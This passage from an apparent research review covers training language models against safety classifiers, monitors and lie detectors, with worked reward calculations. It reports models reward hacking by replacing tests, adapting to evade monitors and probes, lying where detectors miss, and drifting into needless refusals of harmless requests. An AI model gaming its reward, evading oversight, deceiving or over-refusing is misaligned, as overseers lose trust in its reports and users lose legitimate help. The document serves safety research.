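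Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models had learned to avoid detection. The model trained with the judge finished slightly better at programming than it had started, and the one trained with the probe finished slightly worse. A model trained without the loophole did far better than either.

### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi call a classifier's error random if its probability depends only on the correct label, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the response, such as its format. A model can learn to produce or avoid the property that triggers a systematic error, which it can't do for random errors.

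Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the correct labels. The 90% and 70% versions matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing reward hacking and at improving the model's programming.

With the 90% version, hacking doesn't pay. A successful hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them nine times out of ten:

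$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling, passes the tests about 35% of the time, and loses 3 points to a false alarm one time in ten:

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

The first row of the table contains these figures, and the other rows repeat the calculation for the other monitors. The error rates for the two real monitors are those that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

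| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest responses flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language-model judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The 70% monitor catches about as many hacks as the judge and flags more than eight times as many honest responses, yet it did at least as well in training. The judge's error rates were measured before training and got worse as the model changed, while a simulated monitor's error rates stay the same whatever the model writes. The 70% monitor is a weak baseline, though, because hacking under it earns twice as much reward as an honest attempt, so a model that finds the loophole should keep using it.

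The table also shows why accuracy is a poor way to choose a monitor. The judge is only four percentage points less accurate than the 90% monitor, but most of its errors are missed hacks, so hacking and trying receive almost the same reward from the start.

Egashira and colleagues tracked the error rate in their arithmetic experiments. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct number. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, which is why learning stalled. The checker's rule stayed the same, but the model's wrong answers had moved into the range it accepted. The same kind of change lowered the invented guard's recall from 94% to 67% when evasive answers became common.

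Rejecting correct answers did less damage. When a checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and then improved almost as much as usual. A guard that wrongly flags harmless answers could do more harm than such a checker, because the model can also avoid those flags by refusing to answer.

### Penalty size and recall

In the coding task, Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points, against a reward of 3 points for passing the tests. They also varied the monitors' thresholds to change recall. Small penalties and low recall failed to stop the model from hacking, and it did not need to evade the monitor. By the same calculation as before, hacking still earns an average reward of 2.5 when the judge has 67% recall and the penalty is 1.5.

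To compare settings, the researchers divided the average penalty by the average of the other rewards during the first 20 steps, before hacking appeared. Fewer runs ended in hacking when this ratio was higher (correlation −0.65). But for probes, a higher ratio also went with lower probe scores (correlation −0.24), which mean that the model's activations had adapted more to the monitor.

Very strong penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty was double the reward for passing the tests and grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed, meaning the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level. A penalty that grows with the score lowers the reward for nearly every response, including honest ones, so the easiest way to raise the reward can be to stop trying to pass the tests. Using a guard model's probability as a reward has the same drawback.

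### Dropping flagged responses

A training program can drop a flagged response instead of penalising it, so that the response affects neither the group's average nor the model's update. The table compares the two methods on an invented group of four responses in the coding task. Two solve the problem, one fails without hacking, and one is a hack that the monitor flags.

| Response | Advantage with no monitor | With a 3-point penalty | With dropping |
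|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct solution | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Honest failure | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.41 |
| Caught hack | +0.58 | −1.00 | No effect |

Dropping the hack stops training from reinforcing it but doesn't make it less likely. In this group, only the honest failure becomes less likely.

Wong and colleagues found this weakness even with perfect labels. They dropped every response labeled as reward hacking, and four of the ten runs still ended in hacking. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it successfully replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned the full reward, so training kept reinforcing test replacement. A guard's label could leave a similar gap. If a program drops only Unsafe responses, Controversial ones can still earn a high helpfulness score and become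 more common.

Dropping flagged responses prevented the model's activations from adapting to the monitor when the monitor was a probe, although some runs still hacked the reward. It didn't help with judges. A developer who drops responses can also tolerate more false alarms, because a false alarm removes a training example instead of punishing an honest answer.

### Stronger judges and easier tasks

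Accuracy before training was a poor predictor of which judge would work best. On a fixed set of coding responses, Kimi K2.5 was the most accurate of four judges at 92.3%, and GLM 5.1 was the least at 85.2%, just below Qwen3-235B at 85.7%. During training, however, judges that scored higher on a general index of capability tended to lose less accuracy. The model trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, and the one trained with Qwen3-235B solved 12.7%. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

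Wong and colleagues also suppressed hacking with a new probe, which they trained on responses, including hacks, from three earlier unmonitored runs. The probe worked both when they repeated those runs and in seven others. It had the advantage of being trained on the particular hack it needed to catch. For a guard, the equivalent would be to collect harmful responses that it missed in one run, correct their labels, and train the guard on them before the next run.

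Easier problems also reduced hacking, even without a monitor. The model initially solved the standard problems 20% of the time and the easier ones 49% of the time. On the easier set, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the standard set, and hacking began about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. Before any penalties, honest attempts earn an average reward of about 2.0 on the easier problems, compared with 1.1 on the standard ones. In safety training, the equivalent is a supply of prompts on which the model can already earn a good reward by answering safely and helpfully.

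Wong and colleagues combined these ideas in the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to raise recall, replaced the hardest prompts with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped responses instead of penalising them.

In the biography task, the original judge had no effect. The improved judge eliminated hacking, lowering the rate by 86.2 percentage points. This required both the lower threshold and the stronger judge. Even with the hacking eliminated, Wikipedia supported only 32% of the biographies' claims, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole. The improved probe lowered the hacking rate by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of invented facts in its original data, but it caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training.

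In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced agreement with patients' wrong guesses to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The new threshold raised the probe's recall from 18% to 75%, but also raised the share of honest answers flagged from 10% to 48%. Because the program dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them, the model's medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Penalising that many honest answers would probably have taught the model to avoid ordinary medical advice.

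### What happened to judges outside the reward

A judge that takes no part in the reward can still lose accuracy when a model trains against another judge. Wong and colleagues tested this on the first three coding runs with Qwen3-235B as the monitor. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Accuracy also fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, none of which had influenced the model.

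The estimates are imprecise because there were only three runs. The true fall for GLM 5.1, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 48%. All four judges received the same prompt, which may explain part of their shared weakness. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might be more robust.

If the estimates are roughly right, 70% to 80% of the damage carried over to the other judges. Using an independent judge therefore removes only the errors specific to the classifier in the reward. If the independent judge finds fewer failures after training, part of the drop may be failures it no longer detects. This applies to the Qwen team's use of WildGuard and Qwen3-235B and to the GPT-4o tests of MAGIC, so the true safety gain in each case could be smaller than the independent judge's figures suggest.

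The judge used in the reward lost the most accuracy, so an independent judge is still better. But when all the judges are language models, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Wong and colleagues could detect the fall in accuracy only because they had the real tests to compare with. A developer who uses a safety label has no such test, and would see fewer flagged responses whether the model had become safer or the guard less accurate. The closest substitute is to have people read a sample of responses from late in training.

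### When training against a lie detector produces honesty

Training against a classifier doesn't always teach a model to avoid it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, looked for the conditions under which a model becomes honest instead. They built 65,000 examples in which a chatbot has some information and a user asks about it. Each example has a truthful answer and one that contradicts the information. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest, giving the answers these values:

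| Answer | Value |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

If a detector with recall *t* missed lies at random, lying would earn on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

which is less than 1 whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. A recall of 50% should therefore be plenty. In the experiments with GRPO, however, a detector with recall below about 70% produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers. The misses weren't random, so the model could learn to tell lies that earned 2 instead of the average.

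The same method produced mostly honest models when the detector was more sensitive. One model lied in 8% of its answers after training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, while another lied in 93% after training with a detector that caught 57%. GPT-4o labeled which answers were lies, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

The KL penalty mattered most for weaker detectors. At about 70% recall, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty's weight β was below 0.05, and raising β brought the rate of lying down towards zero. At about 90% recall, β made much less difference. The penalty worked by keeping the trained model close to the starting model, which was honest. Wong and colleagues used a much weaker penalty, with a β of 0.001.

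Cundy and Gleave also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Because the model doesn't write new answers during training, it has little chance to discover which lies the detector misses. The model's lying rate stayed under 25% for realistic detectors. For training with a detector, they recommend recall above 90%, methods with little exploration, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labeling.

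WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 both had recall well below 90% in benchmark tests. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the exact threshold depends on the data, so 70% or 90% recall on a safety benchmark may not have the same effect as it did in their experiments.

### How far the results apply to guard labels

The incentive to avoid detection depends on the reward. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie earned twice as much as the truth. Under the guard-only reward, an undetected harmful answer earns no more than a refusal, so the model gains nothing by producing harmful text that the guard misses. The hybrid reward is closer to the experiments because it penalises refusals, although a safe and helpful answer can earn as much as an undetected harmful one.

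The judge results are a better comparison for guards than the probe results from Wong and colleagues. A guard has fixed weights and reads only text, so it always gives the same response the same label or probability, and its recall on a fixed set of responses can't change. It loses accuracy only when the model starts to write responses that it misclassifies. Wong and colleagues' probes read the activations of the model being trained, so their score for a given text could change as well. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the probe's recall on a fixed set of hacks fell from 89% to 48%, even though the model never hacked the reward and so had adapted only to false alarms. Cundy and Gleave's results are also a better comparison, because their detector read a frozen copy of the original model.

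Lee and colleagues ran the closest experiment on harmful content, using the commercial classifier Jev. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps. The reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm on harmful prompts, and 1 minus its probability that the response was a refusal on other prompts. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and gpt-oss-120b judged the responses during training but didn't affect the reward.

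They measured the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed as safe, and the share of all responses that were harmful and confidently passed as safe. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the classifier passes 10 of them. If only 20 of 1,000 are harmful after training and the classifier passes 6, the share of harmful responses it passes has risen from 10% to 30%, but harmful responses that it passes have fallen from 1% to 0.6% of all responses.

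With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, and clearly in 7, according to Qwen3Guard. The share of the remaining harm that Jev confidently passed rose in most runs. The models became safer even though Jev became less accurate on the harm that remained. In a version that also rewarded helpfulness, the success rate of HarmBench's attacks on Llama fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%, according to HarmBench's own classifier.

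The result changed when Lee and colleagues replaced the probability with a reward of 1 or 0, depending on whether Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose in both runs, possibly because a reward of 1 or 0 doesn't discourage borderline responses. With WildGuard's probability as the reward, gpt-oss-120b detected a similar rise in one of two runs. The guard-only reward is also always 1 or 0, so the rise under Jev's 1-or-0 reward is the most direct warning about it, though that evidence comes from two runs with one model.

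Jev confidently passed some responses from the last 50 steps that Qwen3Guard flagged. Human readers judged only 13.3% of these to be harmful, so Qwen3Guard had overstated how much harm was getting through. Of the 10 responses they judged harmful, other language-model judges, including frontier models, caught at most one. This agrees with the coding results on the limits of independent judges.

### High rewards for the wrong behaviour

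A high reward can be poor evidence of quality if the reward checks the wrong thing. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, GuardAdvisor, to label a user's prompt and give a short explanation. One version of the reward compared keywords in the guard's output with those in the correct answer, and it came close to its maximum of 1 within the first six steps of reinforcement learning.

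The keyword reward didn't require the label and explanation to agree. In one example, the guard labelled a request for bars that skip age checks as harmless, then explained why the request was harmful. This output still earned the reward because it contained the expected label. Software that reads only the label would let the request through, even though a person reading the explanation would expect the guard to block it.

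Huang and colleagues replaced the keywords with a language-model judge, which gave a reward of 1 only if the output had exactly one label, the label was correct, and the explanation supported it. The comparison covers six steps and doesn't test finished guards trained with each reward, so it shows how easily a model could satisfy the keyword reward but not how much that reward would have harmed the finished guard. The experiment also trained a guard, GuardAdvisor, rather than a chat model rewarded with a guard's label. A reward for chat models should likewise check that the parts of a response agree, such as an opening refusal and the text that follows it.

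A reward can also fail when every label is correct. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a short safety message in front of each user's prompt. A separate chat model then answered the prompt, and Qwen3Guard labelled the response. The small model earned 1 for Safe, 0.5 for Controversial and 0 for Unsafe.

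When trained only on adversarial prompts, the small model learned to write refusals whatever the prompt, and even put one before a harmless arithmetic question from GSM8K. This could happen even if Qwen3Guard labeled every response correctly, because a refusal to do arithmetic is safe and the training data contained no prompts on which refusing would have lowered the reward.

The remedy was to mix in harmless arithmetic problems and score the answers for correctness instead of safety. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct one earned

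$$0.8 + 0.2 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{\text{maximum length}}\right)$$

The team chose problems that a chat model already solved reliably, so that a wrong answer would probably be caused by the safety message. As a result, most groups contained only correct answers, so the team added the bonus for short answers to create differences within them.

With this reward, the safety messages lowered accuracy on two reasoning tests by about 0.3% on average. One of the tests was GSM8K, which was also the source of the harmless training problems. The mixture stopped the model from refusing plain arithmetic, but neither test includes the harder case of a harmless request that looks dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Linux process.

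## What developers report about training released models

Developers have used classifier verdicts to train commercial chatbots since at least OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI, DeepSeek and the AI company Reflection describe using general language models with written instructions, or reward models built in-house, rather than public guards such as Qwen3Guard. The Qwen team released a model trained directly on a guard's labels, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, but it has only four billion parameters.

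### GPT-4's multiple-choice reward

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 on human rankings of its responses. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), this made the model much safer, but an early version refused innocuous requests and hedged too much. OpenAI therefore added another reward from what it called a rule-based reward model. This was GPT-4 itself, with no extra training, following a written rubric. It read a response, and sometimes the prompt, and sorted the response into a class such as:

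- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive one
- disallowed content
- a safe response that isn't a refusal

OpenAI rewarded refusals for prompts it knew to be harmful and non-refusals for prompts it knew to be safe. Human reviewers, GPT-4 and the Moderation API had sorted the prompts beforehand.

OpenAI published a rubric with options lettered from A to R. Option A is only for an apology starting with "I" and a statement of inability, with no reasons and no mention of safety or the law. The classifier writes the letter on its own line and then explains its choice, so software can read the letter much as it reads a guard's safety label. The explanation can't improve the choice because it comes after the letter. The options also give more information than Qwen3Guard's refusal label, which is Yes for both a polite refusal and an evasive one.

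To teach finer distinctions, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar acceptable ones and used the classifier to check that GPT-4 didn't refuse them.

GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI credits this to all its safety measures together, which included the classifier, supervised examples, and human rankings of attempts to get around the safeguards. GPT-4 was also a more capable model, so this figure doesn't isolate the classifier's effect.

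### Turning yes-or-no statements into a reward

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, developed the idea into a weighted formula and tested it on experimental models. They had observed that language models judge narrow statements more accurately than they apply a long policy. They therefore split the desired behaviour into propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each one is true, and the total reward is

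$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, $\phi_i$ is the probability of proposition *i*, and $w_i$ is its weight. The sum also includes the probabilities of broader classes such as "ideal", which the program calculates from the propositions.

The desired propositions depend on the request:

| Request | Desired response |
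|---|---|
| Disallowed, such as criminal advice | Hard refusal: a brief apology and a statement of inability |
| Methods of self-harm | Soft refusal: declines, but acknowledges the user's emotional state |
| Acceptable, including borderline requests such as classifying a hateful text | Comply |

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, with a known ranking. For every pair in which response *a* should rank above response *b*, the fitting procedure tries to reduce

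$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\right)$$

This is zero only if the better response scores at least one point higher than the other. The example below uses invented scores for a request that calls for a hard refusal. The weights are +2 for "refuses", −1 for "judgmental" and −2 for "complies".

| Response | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Total |
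|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.75 |
| Scolding refusal | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Working instructions | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the instructions first. Adding the propositions corrects the order, but the polite refusal scores only 0.85 higher than the scolding one, so the procedure would keep adjusting the weights. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, and fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

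Researchers still had to mark which propositions were true of 518 responses, and they used these labels to refine the grader's instructions. The largest grader agreed with the researchers' labels 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%.

### The comparison with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from safety ratings by experienced annotators, and the third used the rule-based reward instead of those ratings. The figures in the table are percentages. For the first three rows, members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

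| | Helpfulness only | Human feedback | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses without disallowed content | 93.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Acceptable prompts not refused | 98.1 | 84.7 | 97.0 |
| F1 of the two rows above | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| Unsafe responses to WildChat prompts (Llama Guard 2) | 14.3 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Unsafe responses to WildChat prompts (the reward's own propositions) | 30.7 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
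| XSTest's harmless prompts refused (GPT-4) | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The model trained with the rule-based reward has the best F1, but this score treats a harmful answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. The model with no safety training also has a higher F1 than the one trained on human feedback. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 2 flagged about four times as many responses as unsafe from the rule-based model as from the human-feedback model. A developer who cared mainly about preventing harm could reasonably prefer human feedback.

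The experiment also compared two whole procedures, so the gap doesn't show that a language model judges safety better than trained annotators. The annotators' ratings made up about 1% of a reward model's training data, while the rule-based scores went directly into the reward, with weights fitted to produce the right ranking. The supervised examples differed too.

Unsafe responses fell by 87% when judged by the reward's own propositions and by 66% when judged by Llama Guard 2. Differences between the judges probably explain at least part of this gap, because the human-feedback model shows a similar pattern, with falls of 99% and 91%, and its reward didn't use the propositions. Overfitting to the reward could also contribute.

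The tests also showed a weakness in the labels for prompts. The human evaluation combined 198 acceptable XSTest prompts with WildChat prompts that a moderation classifier had flagged. The evaluators decided that 283 of the combined prompts deserved an answer and 70 a hard refusal. They therefore considered at least 85 of the flagged prompts acceptable, more than the number that called for a hard refusal. The classifier detected depictions of unsafe content as well as requests for it, which may explain many of its disagreements with the evaluators. Mu and colleagues also used this classifier to help select prompts for training.

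A further test varied the size of the grader. As the grader grew, safety stayed about the same and over-refusal fell. With small graders, the reward seemed to encourage mainly refusal. This fits the theoretical prediction that a classifier's errors on harmless answers increase the relative reward for refusing.

### Scoring the answer instead of the decision to refuse

Both of these OpenAI methods start by deciding whether a prompt should be refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which scores the content of the response. The paper illustrates the problem with judging the prompt through a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the request read like a physics exercise, but refused a more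 suspiciously worded request for the same information.

The new reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \times s$$

The safety score *s* is 1 if the response follows the safety policy, 0 for a severe violation and somewhere between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps in another way, for example with a clear explanation of why it declines and a useful alternative. Invented scores for four replies to the bomb question show how this differs from the guard-only reward:

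| Reply | *s* | *h* | *h* × *s* | Guard-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Declines, then offers other help | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Vague hints at a method | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Working instructions | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike either of the Qwen team's rewards, the product distinguishes the curt refusal from the thoughtful one. It also gives the vague hints a higher reward than the curt refusal, so a model that hasn't yet learned to decline helpfully could drift towards borderline answers. OpenAI reduces this risk by first training the model on supervised examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal that offers an alternative.

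Rewarding a helpful refusal also makes the safety classifier's mistakes less dangerous. If the classifier gives harmful instructions a score of 1 with probability *m* and 0 otherwise, their average reward is 0.9*m*. This is higher than the reward for the one-line refusal when *m* exceeds 11%, but higher than the reward for the helpful refusal only when *m* exceeds 67%. A style of harmful answer that the classifier nearly always misses would still get a higher reward than either refusal.

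Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer, so this reward, unlike the Qwen team's, doesn't penalise harmful text in the reasoning.

### What the GPT-5 comparisons establish

Yuan and colleagues compared two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One was taught when to refuse, and the other was trained with the new method. Both models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers. The new method improved safety on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes, and left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones.

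On malicious requests, the average helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain follows from the scale, because the new training encouraged safety advice, and an answer with such advice scores at least 2, while a plain refusal scores 1.

Outside reviewers provide a better check because they didn't see OpenAI's safety policy. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, with three to five people judging each pair. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. This is strong evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because the supervised examples also changed.

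The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 shows a larger improvement. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But GPT-5 had a different design, different training data and greater general ability. OpenAI had also revised its policy on illicit behaviour. It used to judge answers by whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing, and now judges them by whether they would make harm materially easier, so an answer that was unsafe under the old policy could be safe under the new one.

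### Limiting training on a learned reward

DeepSeek trained a separate safety classifier for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in *Nature*, reports that the company collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under its guidelines, and trained the classifier to score each response individually. An appendix instead describes the training data as ranked responses.

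The classifier reads the reasoning and the final answer, while a separate helpfulness model focuses on the final answer. Each general prompt belongs to either a safety set or a helpfulness set and gets only the matching reward. On the 12,000 safety prompts, the reward for content therefore resembles a guard-only reward, and a plain refusal should score well. On another 66,000 prompts, the model earns a reward for helpfulness, which should stop it from refusing everything. But a prompt that looks dangerous and isn't would test safety and helpfulness at once, and a separate reward for each set doesn't directly teach the model to balance them.

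DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking. For mathematics, programming and logic, it based rewards on fixed rules, such as checking the answer. Using learned rewards only briefly probably did more than the KL penalty to limit reward hacking. In the first stage, the penalty's weight was only 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and DeepSeek replaced the frozen comparison model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps. The second stage kept most of these settings.

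The paper compares R1 with its earlier versions on knowledge, programming, mathematics and Chinese-language tests, but the comparison includes no safety test. DeepSeek rates the finished model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o. This rating can't show whether the safety reward made the model safer.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that reward hacking increased as NVIDIA's chat models became more capable, particularly when the reward model was smaller or weaker. Reward models that reason before scoring helped, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new reward model from Ultra itself. These findings concern rewards for general quality. If they also hold for safety labels, a guard with a few billion parameters would be poorly suited to training a model with hundreds of billions.

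### Filtering examples and blocking answers

NVIDIA also uses safety classifiers as filters. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it combined unsafe prompts with instructions that led a model to write suitable refusals, such as suggesting a helpline to someone who mentions self-harm. A content-safety classifier then filtered the responses before supervised training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a more detailed version, in which rules specify whether to offer support, refuse with a short explanation or answer only the harmless part of a request. A moderation classifier then removes responses it flags as unsafe.

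A classifier's mistakes affect the model less directly when it filters training data than when it supplies the reward. If the filter misses a harmful response, the model learns from that example, but it isn't rewarded for generating variations that the classifier also misses. Filtering can still reinforce a classifier's bias towards refusal wording, since nothing in this step favours a useful answer over a bland one.

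OpenAI describes its internal Safety Reasoner as a tool for checking outputs in live services. With the video generator Sora 2, for example, it evaluates the output step by step and blocks unsafe material in real time. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter rules and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks, without retraining Safety Reasoner.

OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't mention using Safety Reasoner's verdicts as a reward for chat models. OpenAI says its main reasoning models learn the safety policies directly, through a method called deliberative alignment. Yuan and colleagues explain that a model first answers with the policy in view, and a judge with access to the same policy discards unsafe answers. The chat model then learns from the remaining answers without seeing the policy. A classifier's verdicts therefore help train these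 models too, but the announcement doesn't establish that they come from Safety Reasoner.

### Over-refusal in the training of Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusual in giving results for separate stages of training. Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. The company trained one copy of the model for general ability and another, the safety teacher, for safety and alignment. It then used distillation to combine them into a final model that learns from both.

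The safety teacher's reinforcement learning used a judge that labels each response as answered, refused or pivoted, meaning that it steers towards something safe. The label passes or fails depending on the request:

| Request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answered | Refused or pivoted |
| Harmful | Refused or pivoted | Answered |

The judge receives information that a guard in a live service usually lacks. For a jailbreak prompt, it gets a plain version of the disguised request, which Reflection found made the judge's labels more accurate. For tasks where the model uses software tools, it gets a description of the unsafe action.

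Although the reward penalised needless refusals, they became more common. Compared with the model after supervised training, success on harmful requests rose by 8.3% during reinforcement learning, while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered the first by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. These are relative changes. If they apply one after another and refer to the same averages as Beam's published final scores, they imply roughly these rates:

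| Stage | Harmful requests refused or pivoted | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 86% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| Final model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost compliance, perhaps because the teacher for general ability hadn't gone through the same safety training. It also erased more than half of the gain on harmful requests. Reflection saw the same rise and fall across several rounds of development, so the pattern is unlikely to be a chance result from one run.

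The mix of prompts may be part of the cause. Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would pass 83% of the tasks. Mu and colleagues had found that changing the ratio of harmful to acceptable prompts traded safety against over-refusal. Reflection doesn't report training Beam with a different ratio, so errors by the judge can't be ruled out as a contributing cause.

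In early experiments with the same data and method, increasing the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7%, while success on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

Reflection's benchmark uses a scoring rule similar to the reward's, so the two may share errors, which could overstate the gain on harmful requests. Shared errors are less likely to explain the fall in compliance, because training rewarded the model for answering the requests where compliance fell.
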